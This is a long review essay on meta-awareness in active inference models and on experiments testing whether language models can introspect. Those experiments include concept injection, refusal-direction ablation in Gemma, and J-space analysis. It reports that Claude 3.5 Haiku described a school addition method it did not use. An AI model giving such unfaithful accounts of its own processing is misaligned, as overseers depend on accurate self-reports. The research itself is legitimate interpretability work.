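*Recognizing Mind Wandering* (2026) distinguishes between recovering from a lapse of attention and recognising it. In its model of meditation, possible thoughts compete for a workspace that holds one at a time, while a slower monitor weighs evidence about the agent's attention. The model has one variable for entering the phase called meta-awareness and another for recognising the lapse. When the designers added regular checks, the agent sometimes recognised a lapse while it was still wandering, but long periods of wandering went unrecognised. The designers also list which behaviour they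 built in, including the start of mind-wandering, and which the mechanisms produced, making it easier to judge what the simulation has shown.

### "Awareness of being"

In *Awareness of being*, Idei, Suzuki and Yamashita (2026) studied mindfulness using a model in which the meta-prior has a larger role. They trained ten networks on the experiences of a simulated agent that moved around a square looking for food. Each network learned to predict the agent's position, a cue that indicated where the food was, and the agent's energy level. The agent's senses became noisier when its energy was too high or too low, and the networks learned to predict this too.

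The researchers then simulated rest. They gave each network a signal that its energy was steady, and stopped errors about position and cues from affecting it, so that it could imagine moving. They set the meta-prior to values between 0.1 and 10, with 1 as the baseline. At high values, the networks imagined more movement, which the researchers interpret as mind-wandering. They associate low values with a state they call "deep-being", in which attention stays on present sensations from the body.

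The evidence for mind-wandering is stronger than the evidence for deep-being. High values of the meta-prior clearly reduced the time the networks spent at rest in their imagined movements. Low values did not significantly increase that time compared with the baseline (P = 0.16), nor did they significantly reduce the distance covered in these movements (P = 0.31). Free energy was significantly lower and steadier at low values, but at least some of the drop in its level is expected, because the meta-prior multiplies one of the terms in free energy.

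Idei and colleagues describe the meta-prior as "meta-attention" and say that it supports awareness of whichever mode of cognition is active. This seems too generous, because the researchers choose the meta-prior and the network has no belief about its value. The network therefore has less access to its meta-prior than the oddball agent has to its attention, even though both control how much weight the senses get. The network does have parametric depth elsewhere in the model, because it learns to predict how noisy its senses will be. That part is closer to knowledge of the network's own inference than the meta-prior is, although nobody calls it meta-awareness.

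Idei and colleagues suggest that attention directed at the meta-prior itself might correspond to "an awareness of being aware", but they leave this to future work.

### The beautiful loop

They connect this suggestion with the "beautiful loop" theory of consciousness, which Ruben Laukkonen, Karl Friston and Shamil Chandaria published in 2025. As Idei and colleagues describe it, a system becomes aware when its model of the world also models itself, and so gains knowledge of its own capacity to know. "Epistemic depth" is the theory's term for how far a system does this.

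The theory might explain why a perceiver is aware at all, but it would not show whether she can observe her perceptual inference. An agent can model its own existence and abilities without keeping a record of any particular inference. For example, it can know that it can estimate distances without knowing how it arrived at a particular estimate.

It is also unclear how much self-modelling awareness would require. The oddball agent models its attention, and a further level determines how reliably it does so. If epistemic depth is a matter of degree, this small program seems to have a little. Proponents of the theory would then need to explain why a little isn't enough or accept that the program is slightly aware. Idei and colleagues call the theory's connection to their model speculative, and their simulations do not test it.

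### AI that explains itself

In 2023, Albarracin and colleagues proposed using the three-level architecture in AI systems that could explain their decisions. Such a system would keep an up-to-date model of its states, beliefs and goals. It would monitor its own processing, and a large language model would put the results into ordinary words for users.

The proposal would provide two kinds of access to the system's states. Engineers could read its beliefs directly because an explicit generative model has labelled variables, whereas an ordinary neural network's beliefs are hard to read. The system would also infer and report its own states of mind. Albarracin and colleagues present both as advantages, but the first makes it harder to count the second as introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues require introspection to be more reliable than any method that a third party could use with no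 more effort. An engineer who can read that the system gives "distracted" a probability of 0.69 knows this at least as reliably as the system does, and with very little effort. A self-explaining system could therefore be valuable and still fail to meet this definition, because it would be so easy to inspect.

The language model might also introduce errors by producing a reason that sounds right but doesn't match the system's actual state. Developers could check for this with a version of the switching test, in which they change how heavily the system weights its evidence while keeping its decision the same, and see whether the explanation changes.

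Albarracin and colleagues did not report a working system. They point to a 2019 model by Smith and colleagues that could report its own emotional states, which covers one part of the proposal. It is unclear whether anyone has since built the complete architecture. The networks that Oyama, Idei and their colleagues built are not complete versions of it, because neither explains anything to a user.

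### What the name "meta-awareness" adds

An engineer could use the equations of the oddball model for a security camera. The lowest level would estimate whether a shape was a person or a shadow. The middle level would estimate whether the lens was clean or dirty, and give the image a precision of 2 if it was clean or 0.5 if it was dirty. The top level would represent how well the dirt detector was working. The camera would clean its lens after one sign of dirt if the detector was good, or after three if it was poor. The arithmetic would be the same as for the oddball agent, but few people would say that the camera had meta-awareness.

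Defenders of the oddball model could reply that dirt on a lens is outside the camera's inference, whereas attention is part of the agent's own inference. This is reasonable, but the equations do not capture the difference, which depends on whether "distracted" refers to noise in the signal or to a weight the agent has applied. An agent that attributed its uncertainty to the world, as the driver in fog did, would not be modelling its own attention.

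Sandved-Smith and colleagues define meta-awareness as the capacity to notice explicitly what is currently in consciousness. If anything in their simulation corresponds to noticing, it is the attentional level's inference that the agent is distracted. The variable they call "meta-awareness" only determines how much weight the evidence for that inference receives, and they changed it by hand. Comparing high and low meta-awareness therefore shows that an agent corrects its lapses sooner if it gives more weight to good evidence about its attention. This follows from Bayes' rule and doesn't depend on what the variables are called.

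*The Role of Valence and Meta-awareness in Mirror Self-recognition* (2022) describes how a third level could represent whether an agent is aware of its own emotional state. But in the simulations, the modellers left out this level and changed a single precision by hand. At a low precision, the agent relied more on its direct experience than on its beliefs about its emotions. The modellers could therefore produce the expected effects of more or less awareness by changing a number that the agent did not represent.

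The models can still be useful as theories of human awareness. Whyte and colleagues recommend simulating well-studied experiments on consciousness and matching the model's variables to aspects of experience. But they also say that active inference is novel for its generality rather than for unique predictions, since other approaches are often consistent with it or equivalent to it. Matching a variable to an experience therefore requires separate evidence. *From self-organizing systems to subjective temporal extension* also uses the states "focused" and "distracted", to help model how long a stretch of time seems present to someone. The architecture may suit both purposes, but because it is flexible, a successful simulation only weakly supports any one interpretation.

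Sandved-Smith and colleagues present their simulation as a first step and plan to fit the model to behavioural, neural and qualitative data. Fernández Velasco and Loev note that the simulation is meant as a proof of concept. On this reading, "meta-awareness" names the hypothesis that people catch their minds wandering by inferring the state of their own attention.

Researchers could test this hypothesis against Oyama and colleagues' threshold. They would interrupt people at random moments during an oddball task and ask whether their attention had drifted and, if so, whether they had already noticed. If people notice a lapse only because their errors have built up, a reminder to check their attention should make no difference as long as the errors stay the same. If they weigh evidence about their attention, the reminder should increase the weight they give it and so help them notice sooner.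 The researchers would have to fit the model to some reports and use it to predict others, since any model with enough adjustable precisions could probably be made to fit the reports it was built on.

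## Is part of the model hidden from every agent?

The simulated agent that noticed its own lapses of attention never estimated the variable its designers called meta-awareness. They could have added a level that did so, but nothing in the agent would then have estimated the settings of the new level. Several researchers argue that every agent must have some limit of this kind. Their arguments might support any of three conclusions:

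- No agent can observe all of its inference at once.
- Every agent has some fixed part of its inference that it can never observe.
- No agent can observe its perceptual inference.

An agent that cannot observe all of its inference at once may still be able to observe every part over time, just as a person can see every side of a house by walking round it. Even if some part always stayed hidden, that part might not be involved in perception.

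### A policy over policies

Limanowski and Friston argue that an agent's beliefs about what it is doing are necessarily transparent, meaning that the agent can never direct introspective attention at them. In active inference, an agent selects policies that include expectations about precision. A policy of looking to the left, for example, includes the expectation that the left side of the scene will supply precise data. On their account, introspective attention also consists in predicting precision, so directing it is already part of carrying out a policy. To attend to that policy, the agent would have to assign it a precision, which would take another policy. It could attend to this second policy only through a third, and so on without end.

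Such beliefs can still be conscious. A driver who is turning left knows that she is. But according to Limanowski and Friston, she can't experience this belief as something her mind has constructed, as she might experience an afterimage. Their claim covers only a minimal sense of being someone who is acting. They accept that people can come to see other beliefs about themselves as constructed, such as their idea of their social self.

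Limanowski and Friston's main example is saccadic suppression. When a person's eyes jump from one point to another, the image sweeps across her retina, but she does not see the scene rush past. They explain that by committing to the eye movement, she also commits to giving little weight to the prediction errors that the sweep produces. Suppose the image moves at 300 degrees per second while her brain expects a still scene. If the expectation and the visual signal had equal precision, the best estimate would be 150 degrees per second. If the signal has only a hundredth of the expectation's precision, the estimate falls to about 3. She cannot reverse this weighting until she selects another action.

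The example shows a limit on control, but being unable to change a weight does not stop someone from finding out about it. A woman who looks from one of her eyes to the other in a mirror never sees them move, but a friend beside her does, and from this she can work out that her brain suppresses the motion. She relies on outside evidence, but the example does not rule out an internal route, such as a stored record of the weight.

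### Can an agent estimate its confidence in a plan?

The regress argument seems to rule out something that existing models already do. The agent that Hesp and colleagues simulated infers γ, the precision that sets how much it trusts the scores it gives its policies. A simplified case shows that this need not involve a policy over policies. Suppose turning left has the better score, and γ is either 2 or 0.5, with equal probability. If γ is 2, the agent expects left to turn out better with a probability of 0.88, and if γ is 0.5, with a probability of 0.62. It then discovers that right would have been better:

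P(γ = 2 | right was better) = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.38) = 0.24

The agent now has less confidence in its planning. It reached this belief by Bayes' rule, without choosing to reach it.

The regress arises only if an agent has to select a policy every time it sets a precision. Limanowski and Friston deny that it must, since they do not count local adjustments of precision as mental action. They could also reply that estimating γ is not the same as attending to a policy. But in Hesp and colleagues' model, a higher level also helps to set γ before the agent plans again, and this looks very much like the top-down prediction of precision that Limanowski and Friston call mental action. A narrower claim may survive, which is that an agent cannot use a single act of selection both to choose a policy and to choose how much to trust that choice. It can still estimate afterwards how trustworthy the choice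 was.

A finite hierarchy therefore avoids the regress, but it always has a top level whose settings the agent does not estimate. The agent's belief about γ, for example, depended on two candidate values and an even chance of each. A further level could estimate those, but its own settings would then be unestimated.

However, this does not make any particular parameter unknowable. Without the extra level, γ would be a fixed number about which the agent had no belief, but with it the agent can estimate γ. The top level could even store the settings it used today so that the agent could examine them tomorrow. Tomorrow's examination would rely on settings that the agent was not examining, but it could store those too and examine them later. The regress argument therefore supports the claim that some settings go unexamined at each moment, but it supports a permanent blind spot only for agents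 that cannot store their settings or pass them to a level that can use them.

Limanowski and Friston's argument does not support the conclusion about perceptual inference. They contrast beliefs about action with perceptual evidence, which they think introspective attention can make opaque. Even if their argument succeeds, someone might still be able to introspect on the process by which she comes to see a car.

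### Treating the self-model as an object

Metzinger's transparent self-model is meant to stop a related regress, in which an organism endlessly models itself modelling itself, which would endanger it if its resources were limited. He suggests that the brain may prevent this by "object formation", in which the self-model stands in for a potentially infinite series of steps. If Limanowski and Friston are right about beliefs concerning action, he adds, philosophers may be mistaking this stand-in for a self.

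Suppose an architect draws a plan of everything that hangs on a building's walls, then hangs the plan in the lobby. To be complete, the plan must include a small picture of itself, which must include a smaller one, and so on. She can stop the series by drawing an empty rectangle where the plan hangs, which is accurate but incomplete. Similarly, an agent could represent itself as the one directing attention without representing how it does so. But an organism with a transparent self-model takes the model for what it represents, so unlike the architect, it doesn't know that the model leaves something out.

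This might explain why self-modelling stops, but not why it has to stop at any particular point. The architect could draw one more plan inside the rectangle with little extra effort. Metzinger offers object formation only as one possible solution. A simpler possibility is that the brain lacks the next level and needs no stand-in for it. To support his proposal instead, researchers would need evidence that the brain produces something in place of the missing steps.

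Complete self-description does not always lead to a regress, either. A program can print an exact copy of its own code without needing an endless series of copies, because it uses the same text twice, once as instructions and once as data. But the programmer supplied that text, so it does not come from the program observing itself, and it does not describe what is in the computer's memory while the program runs. An agent could therefore, in principle, know its own rules completely without observing its inference as it happens.

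### How does a mental action begin?

Metzinger, in *The Problem of Mental Action*, finds another regress in the way people control their minds. He distinguishes mental actions, such as doing a sum or deliberately attending to a lemon on a table, from mental behaviour, such as mind-wandering. Someone who performs a mental action has a conscious goal, usually to know something, and can stop if she wants to. Metzinger thinks people have this control for only about a third of their conscious lives. While they have it, their brains contain an "epistemic agent model", which represents them as able to acquire knowledge.

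The difficulty is explaining how a deliberate shift of attention starts. If a further act of attention had to cause the shift, that act would need another to cause it, and so on. Metzinger also warns against a "bubble in the bubble", in which a small inner agent is in control and is as cut off from the rest of the brain as the brain is from the world. That agent would also need to be explained.

He can explain how deliberate thinking begins without an earlier choice to think. A wandering mind constantly produces spontaneous thoughts, which compete with one another, and a mental action begins when the brain latches onto one of them and brings it under control. He is not sure that the same explanation works for attention. But sights and sounds also compete for attention, and a loud noise can capture it without any earlier decision to attend to the noise. If a person's goals influenced this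 competition, they could shift attention deliberately without any earlier act causing the shift.

On Metzinger's account, people do not observe how their mental actions begin. The causes are unconscious, so the start of control comes as a surprise, and he suggests that the brain explains the surprise by representing a self that caused it. If he is right, the feeling of having started to think about something is an inference, and possibly a mistaken one. But this claim about human brains does not show that every agent must be unable to observe how its mental actions begin. An engineer could build an agent that recorded the strength of each competing thought and consulted the record.

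Metzinger also points out that the brain has no receptors directed at itself, so it cannot sense its own workings as it senses the body. But to learn about its own inference, an agent needs suitable internal connections rather than receptors. A computer program can read its own memory without a camera, and one brain area can receive signals from another without a sense organ between them.

Pezzulo (2018), in *The Problem of Mental Action*, a commentary on Metzinger's essay, asks when an agent should choose a mental action over a physical one. He imagines someone about to leave an apartment who has to leave the keys inside. She can close the door at once, first go through her luggage in her mind, or search all the rooms again. The mental check is faster than the search but less reliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance she has forgotten something, that leaving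 it behind would mean a loss of 100, and that a mental check would catch 60 per cent of such mistakes.

| | Cost of checking | Chance of leaving something behind | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the door at once | 0 | 10% | 10 |
| Check mentally | 1 | 4% | 5 |
| Search the rooms | 6 | 0% | 6 |

She should check mentally. If leaving something behind carried a penalty of 500, the totals would become 50, 21 and 6, so she should search the rooms. An active inference agent would compare expected free energies instead of these totals, but it would face the same trade-off. Pezzulo therefore thinks that mental and physical actions can compete in a single process of policy selection.

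Pezzulo adds that a full theory of mental action would need agents that model their own inference and beliefs, including how a mental action would change those beliefs. The woman at the door needs some idea of how often her mental checks succeed, but she doesn't need to know how her memory searches for a missing suitcase. An agent could therefore choose its mental actions well even if most of its inner workings were hidden from it, although Pezzulo's account doesn't require them to be hidden.

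### What the physical theorem proves

A more ambitious argument starts from physics. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, prove a theorem about what any finite physical system can find out about itself. They make these assumptions:

- The system and its environment interact weakly, so most of each takes no direct part in the interaction.
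- The two are separable, which means that they are not entangled in the quantum sense and each has a state of its own.
- All information that passes between them crosses a boundary that can encode only a limited number of bits.
- To get meaning out of those bits, the system uses a "quantum reference frame", a physical standard that serves the same purpose as a metre stick. Any interesting frame takes more bits to build than it reads.

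From these assumptions they derive that a system cannot use a reference frame to determine that frame's size or its complete input-output function, meaning what the frame would do with every possible input. The system also cannot determine the complete function of any other frame, whether its own or something else's. Similarly, one component of a system cannot determine the complete function of a frame in another component.

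The proof compares the number of bits a frame reads with the number needed to build it. A frame that reads 8 bits but takes 200 to build cannot count all 200 by reading those 8. Any other frame either has inputs that the first does not read or lies on the other side of a boundary. As a corollary, adding a monitoring level never makes a system's model complete, because the system can always receive inputs that it cannot predict. Fields and colleagues compare this with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor disprovable.

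They conclude that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory", which is much stronger than what they prove. The theorem concerns complete functions. For non-quantum systems, they derive it from a result by the computer scientist Edward Moore that no finite series of tests can reveal everything a black box does. A box that has given the expected answer a thousand times may give a different one next time. The same is true of cars and other people, and the theorem explicitly covers the environment too. If self-knowledge were confabulation because people lack the complete function, then everything they know about the world through perception would be confabulation too.

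The theorem also allows partial knowledge. The agent at dusk gave its eyes a weight of two thirds. It cannot be certain that it would give them this weight for every possible car, however many of its past estimates it checks. But one component could send another the weight it has just used, since a single weight takes only a few bits. The receiving component would have to rely on this message without checking it. An agent's self-model may therefore be accurate even though, as Fields and colleagues rightly argue, no agent could fully test its self-model from the inside.

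Similarly, an agent cannot use a 200-bit frame to count that frame's own bits, but the number 200 fits into 8 bits, so the agent could store it if someone told it the answer. The theorem limits only what the agent can determine by its own measurements, which is the relevant limit for introspection but not for self-knowledge in general.

Fields and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, a result about idealised computers with unlimited memory. It shows that no general procedure can work out what an arbitrary program computes, even from its code. They infer that a system could not, in general, work out what one of its own frames does from a description of it. This is correct as a statement about all programs, but many individual programs are easy to analyse. Given its own rule for averaging two numbers, the agent at dusk could easily predict its estimate from any expectation and measurement.

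The physical theorem therefore shows that no agent can ever verify the complete function of any of its parts, but not that any part is hidden. Because the theorem applies to every frame in the same way, it gives no reason to think that perceptual inference is harder to observe than reasoning or memory.

### The innermost screen

Ramstead, Albarracin and colleagues (2023), in *The inner screen model of consciousness*, come closest to identifying a specific part that nothing else in the agent observes. Their model relies on Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of states that separates the inside of a system from the outside, so that each affects the other only through the blanket:

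p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

Once the state of the blanket is known, the inside adds no information about the outside. Suppose a blanket surrounds the visual system of the agent at dusk, and only the percept of a car at 14 metres, with a precision of 0.75, crosses it. Then the rest of the agent cannot tell how the percept arose unless the weight and the expected distance also cross the blanket.

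Ramstead and colleagues describe the brain as a nested set of such blankets. They treat each blanket as a screen that the systems on either side take turns writing to and reading from. They identify the blankets involved in consciousness by looking for those that help select actions. An observer outside a blanket can access only the blanket itself and must infer what lies behind it.

If the number of nested screens is finite, one of them must be the innermost. The region behind that screen can read what appears on it, but no deeper level exists to read the region itself, and the outer levels receive only what the region writes on the screen. No other part of the agent would then observe this region directly. If it were always the same region, the agent would have a permanent blind spot.

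But the model does not guarantee that the innermost region stays the same. Ramstead and colleagues note that the blanket around a system can move over time. If this also happens within the brain, a region that is innermost now could later be open to another region. They also hold that researchers can model any part of the brain, from the inside of a neuron to a large network, as having a blanket. Which screen counts as innermost may therefore depend partly on how researchers choose to divide up the brain.

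In this theory, something "not directly observed" is also hidden only in a weak sense. The outer levels have to infer what lies behind the innermost screen, but a person also has to infer a parked car across a blanket, and can still see it. An outer level could likewise learn a good deal about the innermost region from what that region writes.

Visual processing would presumably lie largely outside the innermost screen, because visual information has to travel inwards to reach that screen. The brain could in principle send information about intermediate estimates along the same route as the finished percept. So perceptual inference would not have to be hidden, even if the innermost region always were.

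### A limit that moves

Counting states is enough to show that no agent observes all of its inference at once, with no need for quantum theory or an infinite regress. Suppose an agent's complete state consists of ten switches, three of which form a monitor that represents the agent's state. The monitor can be in 8 states and the whole agent in 1,024, so each monitor state has to stand for an average of 128 agent states, which the monitor cannot tell apart.

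The only exception is an agent whose other parts are redundant. If the other seven switches always copied the monitor, the monitor's three switches would be enough to describe all ten. But the agent would have little use for those seven, and a perceiver that has to track a changing world needs most of its states to vary independently.

Under this limit, the agent would always be missing something, but it would not have to be the same thing each time. The monitor could copy three of the other switches, then another three, and then the last one, reading all seven in three rounds if they did not change in the meantime. A second monitor could read the first, or the agent could store the monitor's states and examine them later.

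An agent has a permanent blind spot only if it also lacks any connection or record that could bring certain information to a monitor. That depends on how the agent is built, so one agent may be unable to observe a process that another observes easily. For instance, people lose the separate estimates from texture and disparity but largely keep those from vision and touch. The arguments about regress, counting and screens could not have predicted this difference, because they apply equally to both pairs.

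## Can AI models report on their own processing?

Researchers can examine the structure of a neural network much more easily than that of a brain. They can record a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute between input and output, then change some of them and run the same input again. So when an AI model describes its own processing, researchers can check the description against this evidence.

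Researchers' ability to read a model's activations does not show that the model can report what they contain. Suppose researchers train a small classifier to tell, from a model's activations, whether the model is processing a picture of a dog. If the classifier succeeds, the activations must contain that information. But the classifier is a new mechanism that the researchers built using labelled examples. The model itself may have no mechanism for using this information in its statements about itself.

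### In what sense does a model perceive?

A language model receives text and predicts what comes next. It has no senses, so it perceives only insofar as it infers facts from the text, such as which language a passage is in or what the writer wants. The text often isn't enough to determine these facts, just as an image on the retina isn't enough to determine the size of a car.

A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, comes closer to ordinary perception. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, has an encoder that turns each image into 256 vectors. Its 62-layer language model then processes these vectors together with the words of the prompt. When Gemma names the object in a photograph, it has estimated what was in front of the camera.

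Whether such estimating is literally inference is as debatable for these models as for brains, since nobody gave Gemma a separate prior and likelihood. Metzinger's notion of transparency applies only to conscious representations, and none of the experiments on AI models shows that they have any. The experiments can at most reveal a functional counterpart of transparency, in which a model can report what it represents but not how the representation arose.

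### How a model explains its sums

Researchers can run a simple test of access to steps, the fourth grade, by asking a model how it did a calculation and comparing its answer with the calculation itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the circuits that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, used to add 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

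This explanation describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, but the model did not add them that way. It had presumably learned to explain addition from human writing and had developed its own way of adding during training. Its answer resembles those of Nisbett and Wilson's participants, who explained their judgments by common theories. This is evidence that the model could not access the steps of its calculation in this case, although one kind of calculation in a small model is weak evidence about what other models can report.

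### Planting a thought

In most tests, researchers create a suitable internal state rather than wait for one to arise. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words to get a vector that represents bread. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations, added the vector at one layer, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

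A response counted as a success only if the model claimed to detect an injected thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last requirement stopped the model from working out the answer by reading its own output. With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models Lindsey tested claimed to detect one.

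Injecting the concept of bread might make the model claim to detect a thought only because that claim lets it go on to mention bread. To test this, Lindsey told the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, but it still detected injections in 18 per cent of 50 trials. The injected vectors also did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean", then remarked that the ocean was calm. The injection had affected what it wrote but not what it reported about itself. When an injection was too strong, the model sometimes wrote as though it were perceiving the concept, for example by mentioning a faint speck of dust.

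In another experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. Opus 4.1 could often copy the sentence exactly and also name the injected concept when asked what word it was "thinking" about. The injection had therefore not simply overwritten the input. However, the result depended on the prompt's wording, and the Opus models did much worse when not told to answer immediately.

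Lindsey also made a model appear to have replied "bread" to an unrelated sentence, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually called it an accident. Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own more often if he injected "bread" into the activations from before the reply. Injecting it after the reply had no similar effect. The model's answer must therefore have depended on an earlier internal state as well as on the conversation's text. But the model also invented a reason why bread had come to mind, much as people in choice-blindness experiments justified choices they had not made.

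These results support the first grade, access to content, though mainly the content of an artificial thought rather than a percept. Detecting the injection is a little like the second grade, access to reliability, because the model judges that one of its states does not fit its context. But the judgment is crude, and the experiments do not test access to parameters or steps.

### Noticing that something is wrong

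Later experiments suggest that models may detect an injection without recognising what was injected. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model claimed to detect a thought when there was none. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 4 and 54 per cent of injections, but it named the right concept in at most 14 per cent of trials. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple".

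If the models could partly recognise the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Someone who half recognises a violin might guess "cello", but is unlikely to guess "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect only that something unusual has happened. On this view, the models give correct answers because the injection itself makes them more likely to say the word, whether or not they have recognised anything.

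A second experiment supports the view that naming an injected concept and detecting it rely on different mechanisms. Before asking the question, the researchers made it look as though Qwen had already said the injected word. Qwen then named the concept up to 18 percentage points more often, but detected it at most 11 points more often. If both abilities came from the same mechanism, we would expect the two rates to rise together.

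Injections also made Qwen agree with strange claims. With one combination of layer and strength, it said in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the same layer, it detected its own injections more often than it agreed with either claim. At many other layers, however, it was just as likely to say that another model had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely on the layers where Qwen reported injections in itself more often than in the other model. This seems the right response, but it means a high detection rate alone is weak evidence of introspection.

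*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how Gemma-3-27B detects injected concepts. The researchers found a group of "gate" features, patterns of activity that push the model towards answering "no". These are most active when nobody has injected anything. An injection activates many other features, called "evidence carriers", which suppress the gates. When the researchers returned the gates to their usual level during injections, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. They also tested how often the model named the concept when they made it begin its answer by claiming detection. Returning the gates to their usual level reduced this rate only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's claim that detecting and naming are largely separate.

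The mechanism looks much like the threshold rule that Singh and colleagues imagined, but it is more elaborate. Hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers respond to different kinds of disturbance, and Macar and colleagues showed that no single direction in the activations explains detection. Still, nothing in the circuit they describe requires the model to represent the disturbed state as its own.

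The gates seem to form when developers train a model to be an assistant. Before this training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not one had been injected. The training also seems to make models deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, Gemma detected 63.8 per cent of injections instead of 10.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing from its activations. In trials where Lederman and Mahowald's models answered "no", the middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as they did without an injection, but the last layers suppressed it.

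### Is the access privileged?

Sceptics argue that many apparent cases of introspection in AI are inferences that anyone could make. They often discuss temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) count a model's correct inference of its own temperature as a minimal case of introspection, but not a model's account of how it produced a piece of creative writing.

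Song and colleagues found that models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that a different model could also judge the temperature from the same prompt and text. Someone who reads a disjointed paragraph can guess that the temperature was high, whichever model wrote it. Although temperature is a parameter, these correct answers don't show access to the third grade, because the model reaches them by examining its own results, as the agent with the tape measure did. Temperature is also not a parameter of the model's estimates about the world, because it affects only the choice of words after the network has computed their probabilities.

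A similar dispute concerns self-prediction. Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that they did so better than other models trained on the same facts. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself better without introspecting. Any two models differ in their training and tendencies, and a model's best predictor might simply be the model most like it, which is itself. Even if Binder and colleagues are right, predicting one's own behaviour is different from observing the process that produces it.

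Concept injection largely avoids the objection about temperature, because the model claims to detect the thought before writing anything that reveals it. An observer who sees only the conversation could not detect the thought at that point. Lindsey accepts Song and colleagues' requirement that introspection beat any method a third party could use with as little computation. It is less clear that the model meets this requirement if the third party can read its activations. A simple detector attached to one layer might find injections more reliably than a model that misses four out of five, and would need far less computation. Whether the model has privileged access therefore depends partly on what the third party is allowed to examine.

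Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett raise another problem, which they call causal bypassing. An intervention may cause both an internal state and an accurate report of it without the state causing the report. If adding a "bread" vector simply makes the word "bread" more likely, the model can name bread without its answer depending on any thought about bread. Morris and Plunkett consider models' ability to detect an injection the strongest evidence so far against this, since a bread vector has no direct connection with the idea of injection.

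Injections are also unlike anything in ordinary use. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report low-level internal signals. They found that some of the parts of the model that report planted signals also help to report natural ones, which suggests that the mechanisms that detect injections are useful outside artificial experiments too. However, they say that their results neither support nor rule out privileged access in models without this training. They propose training a separate model to predict the reports. If it did as well as the first model, the first model's reports would not require privileged access.

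### What a model is ready to say

Instead of asking what a model says about one planted state, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for all the representations that a model could put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, now or later in the text. It averages this effect over a thousand prompts:

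J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

Here h_layer is the vector of activations at the chosen layer and h_final is the one at the final layer. Multiplying an activation by J, then applying the network's usual conversion from final activations to words, gives a ranked list of the words the activation tends to make the model output. Averaging separates the words a model is generally ready to use from those it happens to be about to output. The directions that stand for these words make up what Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space.

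Researchers tested whether a model's reports depend on the J-space by splitting the vector for each concept into a part inside that space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice with another. Swapping the inside parts moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the outside parts at the same strength did so in only 5 per cent. Most of what the model represented about a concept therefore had little effect on what it reported, though a researcher with the right classifier could probably still have read it.

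A model's reports can also fail to match the processing that controls its behaviour. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then said that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked, and could still tell that a French sentence inserted into the passage was in a different language. The model thus had access to content when reporting, but only to the copy in the J-space, and an accurate report of that copy would be an inaccurate report of the information it used to write.

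Some information enters the J-space only when the model needs to talk about it. When Claude continues a text with fixed-width lines, it can break its own lines in about the right place, which requires tracking how many characters a line contains. No character count appears in the J-space while it does this. If someone asks how long the lines are, numbers appear there and the model answers correctly. The question may give the model access to a count it was already keeping. But the question also changes the processing, so the model may instead be producing a new estimate. If so, it is learning about the text and not about its earlier processing.

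The method also found intermediate results. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively deeper layers. A model that could report 21 and 42 would have some access to its steps, but it would be reporting intermediate results, like Nisbett and Wilson's acquaintance who remembered his uncle's surname. Reporting 21 would not explain how the model added 4 and 17, which is the kind of process Claude 3.5 Haiku described incorrectly.

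The most relevant of these experiments to perceptual inference used ambiguous input. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two names, for example 60 per cent France and 40 per cent China. In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched suddenly between them as the proportions changed. Mixtures with 70 and 95 per cent of the same country would therefore look almost alike in the later layers if both fell on the same side of the switch.

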